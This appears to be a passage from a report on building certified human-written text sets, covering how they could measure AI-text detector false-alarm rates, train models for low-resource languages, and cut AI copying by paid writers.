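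A set of certified human texts for testing detectors would be affordable because it can be small. If a detector flags none of 3,000 genuine texts, its false-alarm rate is very probably below 0.1%. At the KLiCke pace of half an hour per text, writing them would take 1,500 hours. Separate sets for 20 languages or kinds of writing would take 30,000 hours, or $600,000 at $20 an hour. Each set would need to resemble the text that the detector will judge, because a detector's false-alarm rate on essays is a poor guide to its rate on product reviews.

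Pages from before 2022 are free and already serve as a reference set of human writing, but they cannot show whether people now write more like chatbots. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 33% of English pages contain AI text, using a false-alarm rate measured on old pages. If the detector's false-alarm rate on today's human writing were 8% instead of 4.5%, the same number of flagged pages would imply about 30%. Certified recent text could be used to measure the current rate. It could also be used to test whether new models still predict current human writing well. Kang and colleagues scored their models largely on The Pile, a collection released in 2020, which can't be used to detect problems with more recent writing.

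As training data, certified text would be most useful when it is recent writing in a language that has little of it. A hundred people working full time at the KLiCKe pace would produce about 146 million words a year. Machine-translated corpora are far larger, but they contain what English speakers wrote about, and translation will not supply a Kazakh account of a flood in 2026 or the jokes people made about it. A developer could train on the translated text for general fluency and on the small human-written set for local knowledge. Nobody has tested how much human text this would need.

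Paying people and supervising them would probably improve such text more than testing it afterwards. In Prolific's internal tests, a clear reminder in the question reduced AI use by 61%. If a reminder cut copying from 30% to 12%, then 88% of submissions would be genuine before any test, compared with 80% after Duolingo's test without a reminder. Using both the reminder and the test would give about 93%. The reminder probably works best on people who had not thought much about the rule, so the effect might be smaller at a company offering higher pay.

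A company could also measure its own miss rate instead of using Duolingo's. It could secretly ask 300 of its regular writers to copy-type a chatbot's essay, mix these essays in with the normal submissions, and count how many pass. A bonus for each essay that passed would make the copiers try harder. If 120 passed, the miss rate on the company's own tasks would be 40%, and the company could use that rate and the number of essays it flags to estimate how much of everyone else's writing is copied.
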